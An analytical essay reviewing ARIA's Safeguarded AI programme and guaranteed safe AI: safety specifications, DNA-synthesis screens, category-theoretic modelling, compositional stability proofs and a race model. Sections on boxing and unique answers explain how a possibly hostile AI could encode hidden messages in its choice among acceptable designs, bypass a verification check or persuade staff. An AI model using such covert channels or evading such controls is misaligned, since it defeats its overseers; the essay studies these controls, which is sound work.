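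The formula depends only on whether anyone comes to harm, so a thousand deaths count the same as a broken arm. Ann's death doesn't count, because she would have come to some harm anyway and the formula doesn't measure how severe the harm is. In the last row the AI has saved 101 people and gets no credit for them. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that is right. Some readers will think it is, as a surgeon may not injure one patient to save several others, and some will think it absurd.

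"Doing nothing" is also harder to define than it looks. If the AI has replaced the human control room, and doing nothing means that nobody balances the grid, then the grid collapses in the comparison scenario and nearly everyone is harmed, so hardly anything the AI did would count against it. The operator would do better to compare the AI with the control room it replaced, but that requires a model of how the old staff would have behaved.

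The formula was only an illustration, and engineers could repair all these faults, for example by setting separate limits for deaths and injuries or by counting people instead of events. But each repair requires a decision about whose losses matter and how much. Ammann recognises this in the revised thesis, which keeps the comparison with doing nothing. She devotes part of the tooling strand to who should choose the acceptable level of risk, and wants methods for helping diverse groups deliberate about it and for combining their preferences even when information about them is incomplete. Such methods could make a figure such as 1 in 10,000 more legitimate, but they won't help much if the people who agreed on it had different ideas of harm in mind.

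### Specifying less than everything

Ammann's main answer to the specification gap, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a specification need not capture everything people value. Engineers can list the states a system must never enter and describe its task separately. The AI then has to reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden region, which is a familiar kind of problem in control engineering. This is plausible for a grid, because long experience of failures has taught engineers what to forbid, and any competent engineer would include a town losing power. Even with a backup controller, somebody still has to define the safe region to which it returns the system.

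To find the remaining mistakes, Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. Such a tool might well have found the town's blackout. But it works only if people can recognise a bad outcome, which is easy with a blackout and harder with a slow change in how a whole industry behaves.

She also argues that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap, and that hers at least puts the specification where different people can audit it. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles, because it isn't clear how those principles affect what the model tends to do. Being able to audit the specification is a real but limited advantage. Anyone can inspect Dalrymple's two-line formula, but a reader could easily approve it without noticing that Ann's death doesn't count.

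Zac Hatfield-Dodds is far more pessimistic, and in a comment on Ammann's reply he dismissed the claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, thought that narrowing the gap between the world and the specification to the level ARIA's tooling strand aims for would be conceptually easier than the open problems in the rest of AI safety. Neither comment includes a worked specification. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since a specification for a grid can be far from trivial and still have nothing to do with the dangers that worry Hatfield-Dodds.

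### Closed domains and open dangers

Ammann thinks the method best suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety there seems intractable. She also considers it less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their differences.

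An electricity grid illustrates that exception. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. Nobody can predict a single household's demand well, but if the households act independently, the standard deviation of their total demand is only 0.1% of the total, which is small enough for an engineer to work with.

The smoothing depends heavily on households varying independently. If the correlation between any two households is just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 0.1% to 10%. A heatwave can cause such a correlation, and so can an AI that sends every household the same message about prices. So a controller may stay within Ammann's boundary if it only dispatches power plants, but cross it if it also tries to persuade customers to save electricity. Research and development may also fall outside the boundary, because the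 outcome may depend on the ideas of a few people. The revised thesis lists still harder cases as possible applications, including robots in human environments and hospital triage. These are only examples, but they fit her own boundary less well than grids do.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates of guaranteed safe AI describe its scope inconsistently. He wrote that they limit it to closed, well-understood domains, excluding things like natural language, when arguing that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. He saw the same inconsistency when advocates call the method a complement to current practice and then call current practice irresponsible. He granted that the two claims often come from different advocates.

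The complaint of inconsistency has more force when one author makes both claims, as Dalrymple did in the 2024 thesis. The thesis cites warnings of human extinction from AI, then proposes to demonstrate the method on something like a power grid or a mobile phone network. Dalrymple connected the two by claiming that systems with quantitative guarantees could eventually defend society against rogue AI. Ammann argues similarly that verified software and infrastructure would leave both human attackers and rogue AI with fewer ways to cause havoc, and that many narrow applications, each with its own specification, could together cover a wide area.

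This makes the argument consistent, but its importance depends on how much of the danger passes through closed domains. A verified grid controller can reject malicious commands that its specification covers, but if a chatbot persuades an engineer to give a dangerous order, the controller can block it only if the specification also limits what authorised staff may do. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that securing software can be part of an AI safety agenda but doesn't think it is really one in itself, while another commenter considers computer security inseparable from AI safety.

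Persuasion is the hardest case for the method. Ammann raised it herself when she described the target as AI that may no longer be safe to deal with directly, partly because it could model and exploit human psychology. On the forum LessWrong, where her reply appeared, the commenter who asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology also asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids exploiting it. No one in the discussion defined exploitation. A definition would be hard to write, because an AI that frightens a smoker into quitting may use much the same techniques as one that frightens a pensioner into handing over her savings.

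The proposal to limit an AI's output to a small number of bits doesn't require a definition of manipulation, because a program can count the bits. Its proposer thought the limit should depend on the time period, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute could do more damage than the same number over a year. Drugs, disease and other physical influences on the mind would need separate checks.

The first commenter suspected that the whole approach amounted to either not building such AI or using it only for tasks where a verifier can prove that the answer is both correct and unique. If it was the second, the commenter asked, what share of economically valuable work would that leave? Dalrymple gave a figure for that share in 2026.

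### What should a safe DNA synthesiser prove?

DNA synthesis machines are a useful test because advocates of guaranteed safe AI chose the example themselves. The machines make genetic material to order, and the fear is that someone could use one with an AI's help to make something dangerous. The example comes from the wider literature, not from the demonstrations proposed in ARIA's 2024 thesis.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that machines that make DNA should have to formally verify that it is safe for humans. He said this amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson, who read the proposal the same way, argued that the only precise way to predict what a new sequence would do to a person is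 to simulate the whole body over several years, which is far beyond current science.

Steve Omohundro replied, in the discussion under Ammann's post, that the critics had misread him and Tegmark. They had assumed a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The machine would have to prove only that each order was on the list, and the real engineering problem would be to stop a rogue AI from bypassing the check. His account makes the proof much easier, but the critics had good reason for their reading. In their 2023 paper, he and Tegmark had promised that an AI for biochemical design would produce nothing unless it was "provably safe for humans", and a sequence's presence on a list does not prove that.

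Ammann defended a third proposal, a screen that could test whether a sequence can take some step it needs to infect people, and reject every sequence it can't clear. The screen would not have to predict how ill a person would become. She accepts that it would also block some useful medical products. In her fuller plan, scientists would therefore develop countermeasures for the sequences it flags, and laboratories would refuse to make a sequence only if no countermeasure is possible. She says all this is too hard for current capabilities.

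The disagreement is easier to see if *H* is the set of all harmful sequences, *A* is the approved list and *C* is everything Ammann's screen rejects.

| Whose version | The machine makes a sequence only if | What somebody must establish separately |
|---|---|---|
| The critics' reading | it is provably outside *H* | A formal definition of *H*, and the biology to apply it |
| Omohundro's approved list | it is in *A* | That *A* contains nothing from *H* |
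| Ammann's screen | it is outside *C* | That *C* contains all of *H* |

Omohundro's machine has the easiest proof because checking whether an entry is on a list is trivial. The board would have the difficult job of judging each sequence on ordinary scientific evidence. The machine would still suit a factory that makes the same few products every day, but a research laboratory would have to wait for the board whenever it wanted a new sequence.

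Ammann comes closest to meeting the critics' challenge, because her screen is meant to show that whatever it accepts can't cause a certain kind of harm. She needs to know only that *C* covers *H*, not exactly where *H* ends, which weakens Dickson's argument about simulating whole bodies. But whether *C* covers *H* is a question about biology, and answering it raises all the difficulties of trusting a world model. Her screen also deals only with infection, while Dickson noted that a sequence can do harm in more than one way.

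The critics are right that nobody can write and verify the specification they attacked, but Omohundro's machine doesn't need it, as he says. They disagree mainly about which specification should be called "safe".

By July 2026 Dalrymple had moved away from verifying that genetic sequences are harmless. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he would instead verify that an automated factory makes only protective equipment, such as masks. This specification needs no definition of a harmful sequence, because the protection comes from the equipment. But people must make and use the equipment in time, which no proof about the factory can ensure.

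### How much work has one right answer?

In the same interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, asked Dalrymple to imagine that the world had agreed to pause and to use superintelligent AI only in ways that were demonstrably safe. Dalrymple thought the method made this technically possible for tasks in which people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard, and he guessed that such tasks generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. Engineers would keep the AI in a secure container and give it problems with provably unique answers.

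Uniqueness matters because an AI that can choose among several acceptable answers can use the choice to send a message. Suppose it designs a mask, and the specification permits thirty tiny marks on the surface, each present or absent. That allows more than a billion acceptable designs, so the AI's choice can convey 30 bits, enough to spell any six-letter word. If only one design is acceptable, the AI can either supply it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

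Dalrymple would add a ranked list of perhaps fifty tiebreakers. Among the mask designs that meet the targets for cost, weight and efficiency, the AI would have to choose the smoothest. If several were equally smooth, it would have to choose the one with the most uniform curvature, and so on down the list until only one design was left. The tiebreakers are meant to leave the AI no room for choice, and people may not care about most of them.

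Requiring the AI to show that a mask is the unique best answer makes the proof much harder, because it has to prove that every other possible design is worse, not just that one mask is good enough. Ammann allows a looser version in which the verifier only limits how much information the choice can carry. A limit of ten bits, for example, would permit about a thousand equally good designs. This would probably make more work feasible, but it would also let a possibly hostile AI communicate slightly more information.

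Dalrymple called the 5 to 12% figure a guess, and he did not list industries, show a calculation or say which country he meant. In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, it would be £150bn to £360bn a year. That is a large market, but he said it was "way less" than unrestricted AI could offer.

The 5% threshold in the 2024 thesis was a share of the value of unconstrained AI, while the new figure is the share of GDP that comes from suitable tasks, so the estimate does not show that the programme has passed the threshold. Suppose suitable tasks make up 10% of GDP, and unconstrained AI would double the output of every task. If safeguarded AI also doubled the output of the suitable tasks, it would deliver 10% of the unconstrained gain. If the extra work of specification and proof halved its benefit, it would deliver 5%, exactly the threshold. At the bottom of Dalrymple's range,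 the same halving would reduce it to 2.5%.

The estimate leaves 88 to 95% of GDP outside the strictest version of the method. Some of that work could still carry a weaker guarantee. For example, the gatekeeper in the 2024 thesis accepts any controller that provably meets its specification, even if others would do as well. But the work left out must also include most teaching, care, management and conversation, where there is seldom one right answer and an AI has the most opportunity to influence people. Anyone who wants to use a very powerful AI for such work will have to trust the AI itself to some degree. Dalrymple now expects that many AI systems will deserve this trust, and he has stepped down from leading the programme to work on making them wiser.

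## Does the programme need category theory?

To prove anything about a power grid, engineers first need a language for writing the world model and the safety specification. Many such languages exist. Engineers describe the flow of power with differential equations, which give how fast each quantity changes. Planners use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens representing, for example, patients or doses of vaccine move between places when certain events occur. Forecasters use probabilistic models, and the controller that needs checking is a neural network. Difficulties start when one model depends on another. In 2024 Dalrymple gave the example of a lockdown, which belongs in a model of an epidemic but also changes the demand for electricity.

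He therefore asked the theory teams in the tooling strand for one language in which people and AI systems could write all these models and join them together. He and Ammann chose category theory as its basis. Category theory describes things by the arrows between them. Its central rule is that an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine to make an arrow from A to C. If the arrows are components and the letters are kinds of plug, then components with matching plugs join into a larger component, which engineers can join to others. Ammann points out that Petri nets, electronic circuits and many other modelling languages consist of diagrams in this sense, and she is betting that this common form will let one language express them all.

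### What the language has to express

Dalrymple listed five families of languages to unify: differential equations, Markov processes (in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance), hybrid systems that mix smooth motion with sudden switches, Petri nets, and probabilistic models. He put large language models in the last family, as programs that make random choices.

Dalrymple also wanted to drop most of the usual assumptions about what a system's states can be. Many verification tools work best with a finite number of states, but a voltage can take infinitely many values, and the temperature at every point of a room takes infinitely many numbers to describe. He would require only that the set of states be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of well-behaved pieces covers it. The number line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on eventually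 reach every number. His notion of dynamics was just as broad and included any rule for deducing one part of a system's history from information about another, whether or not chance is involved.

The language must also handle ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty together, which is hard because it has to keep track of which comes first. Suppose a storm will bring down either the northern or the southern power line, each with probability ½. Demand will also surge in one of the two regions, but nobody can say how likely either region is. The operator fears a surge and a failure in the same region. If the surge can't depend on which line falls, the chance of this is exactly ½. If the surge comes after the storm and may depend on it, the chance could be as high as 1. In an appendix, Dalrymple calls this dependence on order very inconvenient for programming and asks whether a different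 construction could remove it.

In the revised thesis, Ammann compares the programme's ambition with the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd proposed that users should see data as tables and request it by its content, while the software worked out how to find it. A company could then reorganise its storage without rewriting every program that used the data. SQL, the query language based on this model, is still widely used. Ammann hopes for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users.

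The comparison with Codd explains the programme's aim, but ARIA's task is much harder. Codd asked people to learn one simple structure, and businesses already had payrolls and stock lists to put in it. ARIA's language has to represent a far greater variety of things, and few organisations keep formal world models. Ammann expects AI agents to use the language, which helps because they may have no trouble with abstraction that most engineers would find forbidding. But people still have to audit the models, so they need to be able to read them without seeing that abstraction.

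### A field with many doubters

There is little published criticism of ARIA's own theory work. Most of the doubts are about applied category theory as a whole, and many come from people who work in it. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, the science writer Natalie Wolchover (2026) found more than 100 mathematicians in the field and plenty of scepticism around them. Matteo Capucci, a mathematician on ARIA's programme, told her that "nobody likes us" was not completely true, "but it's a bit true". Some doubts are about category theory itself. Clémentine Laurens reports in the magazine *Epsiloon* that many mathematicians speak of it in reserved or even critical terms.

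The most practical objection in Wolchover's article concerns climate science. In 2011 the mathematical physicist John Baez called for new mathematics to describe the biosphere and climate, and hoped category theory would help. He and others told her that climate scientists have not taken it up, partly because their existing models work well enough despite being loosely patched together. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who also works on ARIA's programme, said that when he tells modellers their model would be better if they rebuilt it from first principles, they usually ask how long that would take, and the benefits come only after a big investment.

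Epidemiology is a more encouraging case. Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who worked on Canada's pandemic response, was frustrated that existing software didn't let experts from different fields combine their knowledge. He developed StockFlow with Baez and others. The package lets one specialist model, for example, how health disparities affect infection rates, and then join that model to a colleague's. So the mathematics can produce tools, but Wolchover reports that StockFlow has yet to spread among epidemiologists, although Osgood teaches it to his students.

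Category theorists themselves have argued about the reasons in *ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)*, an online discussion started by Eric Downes (2024). Patrick Nicodemus noted that category theory has a long record of success in algebraic topology and programming language theory, but much less of one in engineering or systems modelling, and he thought claims about those newer areas deserved closer scrutiny. Kevin Carlson replied that a scientist who wants to make serious use of the field probably still has to collaborate with a category theorist. Baez agreed, and said it had taken him ten years to reach the point of helping people create useful software. This is awkward for ARIA, because Dalrymple promised a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use.

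Ryan Wisnesky, whose company Conexus sells database software based on category theory, described how the mathematics can produce a correct but useless result. The first time he ran a program for moving data from one database to another, it replaced the names Alice, Bob and Charlie with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. This was mathematically correct because category theory treats two sets as interchangeable when their members can be paired off, but the names were lost. Wisnesky needed a research post with David Spivak, the mathematician behind the program's theory, to explain the problem fully and work out its consequences. Similarly, a proof that a power line is safe would be useless to a grid operator if it didn't identify the line.

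Some of the field's habits have made this harder. In Genovese and Hedges (2020), Fabrizio Genovese felt that reviewers for the field's annual conference were penalising papers for including code. He also complained that category theorists sometimes take a practical problem and model exactly the property that nobody in practice cares about, and Jules Hedges had noticed the same thing. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) reports that by early 2025 Hedges was working at a Glasgow laboratory that ARIA supports, so ARIA's teams include people who know these weaknesses well.

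In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned to judge the theory work largely by how much the participants built on each other's results, and partly by subjective review. Mathematicians could meet that standard without producing anything an engineer would want. After feedback about usefulness, he did bring the applications teams in early so that their needs could shape the theory. The pure mathematician David Michael Roberts proposed a much stricter test in an exchange with Baez (Roberts and Baez, 2025). He said that applied category theory must deliver value to people who want to solve their own problems and don't care about category theory, or else remain an intellectual curiosity.

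Baez has written more than most outsiders about ARIA's programme itself, but his reservations are mainly ethical. The programme uses some of his mathematics, but in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) he explained that he had stayed out because he avoids work connected to AI. He guessed that the organisers chose category theory because software built on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. He didn't say whether he expected the approach to work.

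### Would existing software do?

The climate modellers' answer suggests a broader objection, that ARIA could have extended the verification tools engineers already have. Capucci partly conceded this in a comment under Baez's post. He wrote that much of the work combines existing things, including established methods for checking models and verifying programs, and that the innovation is mostly in doing all of it at once. On his account, category theory joins these methods, so it should be compared with other ways of joining them.

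ARIA's spending partly fits that account. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and several are closer to mainstream verification than to category theory. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, for example, works on supermartingale certificates, which prove facts about random systems using a quantity whose expected value never rises. Radu Calinescu at York leads a project on a general framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance.

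According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK had the very large job of integrating the formalisms from many teams of category theorists. By November 2025, Dalrymple had cut all but a few teams off from the main project, and the teams he cut off were free to pursue what they liked. The remaining work consisted of software for programming with categorical concepts, Myers's own theory of how systems combine, and some example applications. Baez, an outside observer, apologised in advance for errors. If he is right, the programme has narrowed its theory work by relying more heavily on category theory.

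The programme's first applications are in ordinary software, where a new modelling language is least needed. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Engineers had verified seL4 by 2009, long before ARIA proposed a common modelling language. She expects the programme to move later to software that runs on many machines at once, then to systems whose behaviour depends on hardware, physics and chance. The case for a unified language gets stronger at each step. Existing proof tools may well be enough for ordinary software, and a success there would be little evidence that the programme needs category theory.

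### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should stop building their own ideas about the world into AI. He observed that systems that use ever more computing power to search and learn have repeatedly overtaken systems that rely on such ideas. A hand-built language for describing the world could be overtaken in the same way.

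Dalrymple quoted Sutton in the thesis and agreed with him. He said the programme would write a meta-ontology, a framework in which others can write ontologies, rather than an ontology itself, which is a list of the kinds of things in the world and their possible relations. Ordinary differential equations are one such framework, because the modeller decides whether *x* is a voltage or a number of infected people. In ARIA's case, AI assistants would do much of the modelling, supervised by experts in each field.

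This answers the objection to hand-coded knowledge about grids or diseases, but it is less convincing about the framework, which people also built by hand. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only methods that can find and capture the world's complexity, and a modelling language can't find anything without an AI or a person to use it. His lesson is mainly about performance, though. Dalrymple also needed models that people could audit, and a learned simulator might predict the grid better but be useless as the basis of a sound proof.

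ARIA's change of course raises a newer form of the objection. If frontier AI models are good enough to make the cancelled machine-learning strand unnecessary, they might also write an epidemic model in one existing language, a grid model in another, and the code to connect them, without a common language. The weak point would be the connection. Suppose the epidemic model counts people at home each day, while the grid model expects households at home each hour. The combination could be wrong even if both models were flawless, and a proof about either one wouldn't reveal the mistake. A common language with exact rules for joining models would let a proof checker check the connection. Other mathematics might also supply such rules, but they are needed from somewhere, and the need will grow as AI writes more of the models.

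### Two stable parts, one unstable whole

Participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether category theory could be used to combine safety proofs for a system's parts into a safety proof for the whole. This matters because the number of possible states multiplies as engineers combine components. Ten components with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but checking the components one at a time would involve only 1,000 states. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, gives a partial answer.

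They started from a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a battery draws at most 5 megawatts as long as the grid's frequency stays above 49.5 hertz, and a generator keeps the frequency above 49.5 hertz as long as the battery draws at most 5 megawatts. The argument holds, despite looking circular, if each guarantee depends only on the component's present state. When both components are in safe states, their outputs meet the guarantees, so their inputs meet the assumptions, and both components will be in safe states at the next step too.

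Capucci and Myers noticed that a component with such a certificate has the same mathematical form as a component without one. The wiring between components also has this form, so it can have a certificate too. If the components and the wiring all have matching certificates, the combined system has one automatically. They then adapted the idea to Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities used to prove that a system will settle down.

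A small case shows what such a method has to handle. Take two neighbouring regions of a grid, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ measure how far each is from its steady state. Each region's controller reduces its own energy at rate *a*, while disturbances from the neighbour add to it at rate *b*:

*dV*₁/*dt* = −*a*₁*V*₁ + *b*₁*V*₂

*dV*₂/*dt* = −*a*₂*V*₂ + *b*₂*V*₁

Let *a* be 2 in both regions and start both energies at 1.

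| Time | No connection (*b* = 0) | Weak connection (*b* = 1) | Strong connection (*b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 20 |

The energy grows without limit with the strong connection, even though each region is stable on its own. Correct proofs that each region is stable therefore don't prove that the grid is stable.

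The missing fact is a condition on the connection. A weighted total, *V*₁ + *cV*₂, can serve as the energy of the whole. Its rate of change is −(*a*₁ − *cb*₂)*V*₁ − (*ca*₂ − *b*₁)*V*₂, so it always falls if *c* is between *b*₁/*a*₂ and *a*₁/*b*₂. Such a *c* exists exactly when *a*₁*a*₂ > *b*₁*b*₂. The weak case meets this condition, since 4 is greater than 1, but the strong case doesn't, since 4 is less than 9. Control engineers have long used conditions of this kind, and deriving this one doesn't require category theory.

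Capucci and Myers's worked example is a chain, in which one system feeds another but gets nothing back, rather than a two-way loop. They credit the result to the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. In the arithmetic above, a chain has *b*₁ = 0, so the condition always holds. But their framework does allow feedback, so its rules can also be applied to the loop. Each connection has a "slack", which measures how much of the guaranteed decay the connection uses up. In units of time where each region alone loses energy at rate 1, the slack is 0.5 for the weak connection and 1.5 for the strong one. The slack has to stay below 1, so the weak loop correctly passes and the strong one correctly fails.

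If the loop is uneven, with *a* still 2 but *b*₁ = 3 and *b*₂ = 1, the grid is stable because *a*² = 4 is greater than *b*₁*b*₂ = 3. But Capucci and Myers's rules combine certificates by adding them, and the plain sum *V*₁ + *V*₂ rises whenever *V*₂ is larger than *V*₁. The rules therefore fail to certify this stable grid unless *V*₂ is first multiplied by a weight such as 1.75. An engineer or an AI has to find that weight, and the rules can then confirm that it works. This fits the philosopher Colin McLarty's remark in *How category theory is applied* (2019) that this kind of mathematics doesn't solve the hard problems, but clears away a tangle of trivial ones so that the hard problems stand out.

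Two regions involve little complexity, but a thousand components could involve a lot. A program that applied the same rule at every connection would then be valuable, especially if AI agents kept changing the design. The framework also includes a rule for transferring a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one, provided that every movement of the detailed system corresponds exactly to a movement of the simplified one. That would help with the large world models in ARIA's plans, for which a proof covering every detail may be infeasible.

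There is weaker support for the promise of one language for every kind of system. Capucci and Myers have a general theorem that covers ordinary step-by-step machines, but it doesn't cover Lyapunov functions, so they had to build that case separately. One reason is that their general construction can't represent the slack. Their worked examples also join systems of the same kind, so they don't show how to connect a differential equation to a Petri net. Other researchers have proved unifying theorems about when a certificate exists, which is a separate question from how to join certificates. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025), in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, proved that a single set of axioms covers stability in both continuous and step-by-step time. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025) extended the result from a system's movements to the equations that produce them.

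Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work. They also hope to extend their method to supermartingale certificates and thank Giacobbe for discussions, so the category theorists and the verification researchers are at least working on the same problem. With software, two teams of engineers could work on the same large grid model, one using the categorical tools and the other using existing ones, to see which finishes a correct proof sooner. Until somebody runs such a trial, the case for category theory rests on its elegance and its record in other fields.

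## Can verified systems compete with AI that carries no proof?

A grid operator with a good model, a sensible specification and software to handle both may still choose a controller without a proof because it works better, costs less or is ready years earlier. Dalrymple accepted in 2024 that a system's safety doesn't matter unless people will use it in place of something less safe. Performance, timing and buyers' willingness to pay are separate problems for verified systems, and the evidence is more encouraging on some than on others.

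### How long would two rivals wait?

Dalrymple's threshold of 15 years and 5% comes from a game between two players, who could be countries or companies. Each chooses once between a safe path and mainstream AI. For *T* years, a player on the safe path uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. By then those systems are supposed to have made the world safe enough to drop the restriction. A mainstream player uses unconstrained AI from the start. An accident leaves everyone with 0. Winning the race with mainstream AI that causes no accident is worth 1, and winning on the safe path is worth

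*α* = *α*₀(1 − *γ*ᵀ) + *γ*ᵀ

where *α*₀ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that safeguarded AI yields during the wait, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes later income worth less than earlier income. The first term is the income from the years of waiting, and the second is the full income from all the years after.

In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple put the chance of an accident at 50% for mainstream AI and 0.6% on the safe path. In his model, a safe player racing a mainstream one wins 5% of the time. The loser gets 99% of the value if the winner is safe, because he assumed a safe winner would share, and 10% if the winner is mainstream and there is no accident. He discounted the future at 5.33% a year, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time. He then calculated the expected payoffs for the situation he hoped a successful programme would create, in which the wait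 is 10 years and safeguarded AI meanwhile yields about 17% of the unconstrained value.

| A player's expected payoff | If the rival chooses the safe path | If the rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the safe path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choosing mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player whose rival is on the safe path gets 0.66 by staying on it too and 0.51 by defecting, so an agreement would hold. But if the rival has taken the mainstream path, a player who stays safe gets 0.08 instead of 0.28, so a race is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare. Here, a player should choose the safe path only if it is at least 57% sure that the other will. Dalrymple expected public perception to lag behind reality after a success, at 13 years and 6%. With those figures, his formulas raise the required confidence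 to 87%, and rivals who can't check on each other would find it hard to be that confident.

If the wait is roughly 14 to 25 years, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off waiting but each gains by defecting. At 30 years and 3%, which Dalrymple took to be the general view in 2024, both would prefer to race.

The result depends mostly on two of the assumptions: that someone who defects on a cooperative rival nearly always wins, and that the defector then gets the full value unless there is an accident. So an agreement holds roughly when the share of value that the safe path preserves is greater than the chance that mainstream AI goes well. The table applies his formulas to other accident risks and discount rates, with safeguarded AI yielding 5% during the wait.

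| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Longest wait at a 5.33% discount rate | Longest wait at a 1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 10 years |
| 25% | 5.7 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 74 years |

The published threshold of 15 years is slightly too high, since at 5% the agreement fails after 14.2 years. More seriously, Dalrymple didn't estimate the 50% risk of disaster from evidence. He called it "minimally confident", because a figure halfway between certain safety and certain disaster can't be very far from the truth in either direction. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but players would act on their own beliefs. Even at the hoped-for 10 years and 17%, an agreement holds only if they put the risk above about 34%. Dalrymple now expects many AI systems to deserve trust, and anyone who agrees should put a lower risk into his model, which weakens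 the case for waiting.

The discount rate matters just as much. Dalrymple justified 5.33% as the time preference of large flows of capital, but he also plotted payoffs at 1%, a rate economists have suggested for the distant future. At 1%, a ten-year wait is worth agreeing to if the accident risk is above 9%. A government that takes a long view might accept that wait, but a company that borrows at market rates probably couldn't.

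The 5% matters least, because an agreement would still hold for up to 13 years, only a year less, if safeguarded AI yielded nothing during the wait. Nearly all the value of the safe path comes after the wait, when the players use AI freely. Dalrymple assumes that the world will then be safe enough and that the winner will share. If the loser on the safe path kept half the value instead of 99%, the longest wait would fall to less than nine years. Under this model, how soon verified systems could do their protective work is therefore a much greater concern than how well they perform in the meantime.

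### Where learning is strongest

An individual buyer cares about performance much more than Dalrymple's players do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that using AI to develop verified tools and software, instead of building generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive because explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would use software where it performs better. People will still want learned systems for the remaining tasks, and somebody has to deal with the risks of those systems.

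Max Tegmark's version of guaranteed safe AI is the most vulnerable to this objection. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he suggested letting a neural network learn a task, extracting the method it learns, and rewriting that method as code that a computer can verify. His example, from work with Ziming Liu, was binary addition. They trained a network to add, used a program to turn its method into Python, and proved that the Python code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data.

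Tegmark rightly called this a toy example. Programmers already knew how to write an algorithm for addition, but nobody has a short explicit method for recognising a pedestrian, and there may not be one to extract. Tegmark expects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers will learn to separate these from the much smaller part that contains the algorithms. If he is right, Hatfield-Dodds's residue will shrink, but the addition example is weak evidence that he is.

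In ARIA's 2024 plan, the controller could remain a neural network, so the question becomes whether one network can both perform well and be easy to verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts this too, since even a small modern model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann concedes part of the point, writing in the revised thesis that it may not be tractable to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She is more hopeful about neural certificates, Lyapunov-like functions that engineers train instead of writing by hand.

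A guarantee can reduce performance. In the earlier battery example, the certified controller may plan to use only 8 of the 10 units on either side of the target. A controller without a proof can use all 10, so it will probably earn more from the same battery in an ordinary week. If the unused capacity is worth £200 an hour and a failure costs £10m, the guarantee pays for itself only if it prevents at least one failure every 50,000 hours, or about six years. An operator whose batteries rarely fail might sensibly do without it.

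The certified controller that Dalrymple promised had to outperform existing controllers. A verifier may improve performance as well as resilience, because ruling out unsafe actions during training saves the controller from exploring them, and when a proof fails, the counterexample can become extra training data. Dalrymple also asked for applications that already had a working controller to compare with and that ranged in size from almost trivial problems to ones nobody can currently solve. This would have made the comparison fair, because an impressive result on a tiny system could not have hidden a failure to scale.

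Neither version of the thesis reports a learned controller that has a proven limit on risk and also outperforms an uncertified one on a realistic task. The original cites research on training controllers together with certificates, but only as a source of methods. ARIA has cancelled the strand that was to run the comparison, so this part of the programme's case remains undemonstrated.

### What a for-loop does to a tool

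Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an AI tool won't remain only a tool. If a company releases a system that only answers questions, somebody can write a short loop of code that asks it which action would be best for a robot to take next, sends the answer to the robot, reports what happened, and asks again. The question-answering system hasn't changed, but the system, code and robot together now act in the world in pursuit of a goal.

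This is a good argument against any plan whose safety depends on AI never becoming an agent. It is weaker against a gatekeeper, which Dalrymple designed for autonomous systems. His specifications limit the harm over a whole course of events, so they cover a controller that takes a thousand actions in a row, as long as every action passes through the gatekeeper. Some verified products also can't be turned into agents by running them in a loop. For example, a firewall blocks or admits network traffic but doesn't produce plans.

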